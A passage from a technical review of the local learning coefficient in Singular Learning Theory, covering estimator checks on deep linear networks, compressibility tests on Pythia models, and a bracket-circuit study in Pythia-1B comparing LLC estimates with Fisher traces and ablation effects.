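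The optimizer's settings also affect which solution training reaches. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the image classifier ResNet18 had a lower LLC and higher test accuracy when trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum. Most of these runs reached a training loss near zero. None of the three settings appears in the posterior, so the posterior alone can't explain where training ended up. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that training is often somewhat biased toward solutions with a low LLC.

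*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether free energy predicts when a network switches solution. Lakkapragada used a formula from chemistry in which the waiting time before a switch depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 first memorised the training examples and later generalised. Their waiting times followed the predicted trend, but weakly. In a second experiment, with 60 networks that change solution several times, the trend was reversed, and its direction depended on the method used to detect the changes. Lakkapragada judged that experiment inconclusive. Since the chemical formula is an extra assumption, a failure here would be only weak evidence against the posterior hypothesis.

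### Checking the estimator where the answer is known

Nobody can calculate the true LLC of a language model. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between, are the main test case because mathematicians have derived their LLCs. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss of a deep linear network has the flat valleys typical of singular models.

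The first check, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, found good agreement in networks of up to 100 million parameters. But it compared each estimate with the lowest LLC of any optimal setting, and a particular setting's true LLC can be higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this uncertainty by constructing optimal settings whose exact LLC they could compute. They built "special" settings, which have the lowest possible LLC, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" settings are usually less degenerate, and their exact LLC is so laborious to find that they built these only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

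They compared five samplers. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic settings but overall underestimated the LLC at the special settings. At some step sizes it could give the right answer there on average, but a significant fraction of those runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight did better across a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked two networks in the right order, but they overestimated the LLC at generic settings.

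Another practical advantage of RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, is that users can tell when its step size is too large, because its estimates become absurd or fail altogether. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried it on a small language model, where plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of error.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD gives good local estimates. The known proofs that it converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed that limit. The version of the sampler that uses all the data at every step has even been proven to diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the good local estimates have been observed but not explained. They also warn that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. In these networks,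 the LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal settings. In other networks it can be lower, for instance when the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance from that set.

Estimates of the learning coefficient can also be wrong for regular models. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 points and got estimates well below the theoretical value, which is half the number of polynomial coefficients. The cause is probably weak curvature. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the twentieth power is never more than a millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss or the estimate. In any case, 500 points can't constrain 1,000 coefficients. The paper suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials indistinguishable, but that can't be the reason, because two polynomials that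 agree on an interval have the same coefficients. The study's estimates were better for products of two thin matrices, where the fitted curve had the right shape and its main terms were 13–14% too small.

### Compressibility as a second check

For large language models, the best available check is indirect. By the earlier argument about message length, the weights of a network with a low LLC need fewer digits, so they should tolerate rounding to fewer distinct values. Urdshals and colleagues derive a rough formula for the number of bits per weight needed to keep the extra loss below $\epsilon$:

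$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. In a regular model, halving the tolerance costs half a bit per weight. If $\lambda$ is only $d/20$, it costs a twentieth of a bit.

They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

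The agreement is encouraging, since rounding involves no sampling and so can't share the sampler's errors. But the $R^2$ makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because both quantities rose during training, and two quantities that rise together often fit a line well. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, while the fit used the number of levels itself. Over a narrow range the two are hard to tell apart. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between estimated and true LLCs, and note that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings.

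### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues asked whether the components that matter in a known circuit are also the ones with the most tightly constrained weights. They used all 154 released checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets of several types. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too.

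They first identified a circuit using interventions alone. It has 26 components in five stages, which encode the current bracket, update a record of the open ones, determine which type must close next, convert this into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. When they removed the directions that carry the record of open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

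For each of the 144 components at each checkpoint, they then compared two measurements:

- the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in the component's weights, over all directions
- the ablation effect, which is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the component's output

Changes in the two between adjacent checkpoints were positively correlated, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. This correlation was measured with the Fisher trace, not the LLC, although the Fisher trace and the LLC are closely related here.

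Most of the correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. The correlation was also nearly as high for components outside the circuit (0.49) as for those inside it (0.56). A researcher who saw a head's Fisher trace change would learn something about when the model was changing, but little about whether that head belonged to the circuit.

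A simpler quantity matched the ablation effect most closely. It measures how sharply the predictions change when the component's whole output grows or shrinks slightly. Changes in this quantity had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, which is unsurprising because ablation shrinks the same output to zero. Once the analysis included this quantity, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect (0.07).

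At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) gave an order similar to ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Both correlations also depended on how the researchers scaled the weights before perturbing them. With a different scaling and perturbation size, they were 0.86 and 0.56. The true LLC doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* proves, but finite estimates of it can.

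### Samplers that wander off

The same study found a serious problem with the usual estimator. Ji and colleagues first ran plain SGLD with very weak localization. When they sampled the whole model at the final checkpoint, its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to the 10.83 nats expected from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. The estimator was therefore averaging the loss of a nearly destroyed network instead of measuring the loss around the trained one.

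The standard settings of a public software library didn't solve this. The sampled weights typically moved by about three times their usual size, and none of the 48 runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. At the smaller step size, the sampler also lowered the model's loss on the batch it was using. The average loss therefore fell below the starting loss, and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative, although the true LLC can't be.

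Increasing $\gamma$ doesn't help. With no other force acting on it, a weight drifts by about $1/\sqrt\gamma$, so keeping the drift to 5% of a typical weight in this model requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. The pull towards the trained weights then overwhelms the loss, and the draws carry almost no information about it. Ji and colleagues instead drew random perturbations of a chosen size, kept only those that preserved the model's predictions, and weighted them by their loss. They tested plain SGLD, so the problem may be smaller for the preconditioned version that Urdshals and colleagues used. Either way, anyone reporting an LLC for a large model should say how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

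### What the LLC adds to the Fisher information

In principle, the LLC contains information that the Fisher matrix lacks. If the loss is $u^2v^2$, the Fisher matrix at the origin is zero, as it would be if neither weight had any effect. The LLC is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found very little of this extra information at the scales they could measure reliably. When they perturbed weights by 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in loss differed from the Fisher prediction by only 0.04% for the median component. The largest correction beyond the quadratic term varied during training, but it mostly followed a trend common to all components and didn't show which components mattered.

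Curvature alone explains a second difference between the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace. At a high temperature, where the loss has little weight, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. As the temperature falls, each steep direction contributes at most 1/2, and the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions. This count was more specific to individual components than the trace. It tracked changes in the ablation effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). According to Ji and colleagues, circuit components become more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

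The count also never levelled off, growing about sixteenfold over the last hundredfold change in temperature tested, because there was no clear divide between constrained and free directions. A definite LLC would produce a plateau. Without one, the number a researcher reports for an attention head depends mainly on the chosen temperature.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. Contributions beyond curvature could be larger in other cases, for example early in training or where components are redundant.

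### When rivals predict different freedom

Suppose one explanation of a network uses a certain attention head and its rival doesn't. A researcher can perturb that head's weights, keep the rest frozen, and see whether the behaviour changes. But Ji and colleagues show that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect as replacing its output with the output that the changed weights produce. Perturbing the weights is therefore another form of intervention, and removing the head directly is usually quicker. One advantage of perturbing weights is that nobody has to choose a replacement value.

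A component's LLC is also a poor guide to its importance. If an output equals a weight $\theta$ times a fixed strength $s$, plus noise, the weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC whether $s is small or large, but the effect of removing the weight grows with $s^2$.

Explanations that agree about each component could still predict different LLCs for a group of components. For example, they may differ on whether a pair of heads carries one variable or two. Suppose each head has one adjustable weight, with deviations $u$ and $v$ from the trained values. If the heads write to the same variable, the loss may depend only on the sum, as in $(u+v)^2$, and the pair has an LLC of 1/2. If they write to separate variables, the loss is $u^2+v^2$ and the pair has an LLC of 1. In both cases, each head has an LLC of 1/2 on its own.

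Backup components are harder to detect. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output $a+b-ab$ with both weights at 1. Changing either weight alone, even to zero, leaves the output at 1, so each component's own LLC is zero. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. The joint LLC is 1/2, so measuring the components together detects a role that any test of a single component would miss.

The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer form a redundant group, because removing them all does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Their joint LLC estimate was only 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates (3.90 against 4.14). This small gap doesn't show that the heads work independently, because the estimates came from a temperature range where they are nearly proportional to Fisher traces, and a group's trace always equals the sum of its members' traces.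 To use this test on rival explanations, researchers would have to measure at temperatures where the estimate reflects the number of directions, and confirm on networks with known circuits that it can distinguish one shared variable from two.

The LLC also depends on the choice of loss. An LLC computed from ordinary outputs does not reflect how the network responds to interventions. Ji and colleagues define a loss that can include those responses. When it does, the LLC measures how much the weights can vary without changing either the outputs or the responses, which is closer to what mechanistic explanations differ on.
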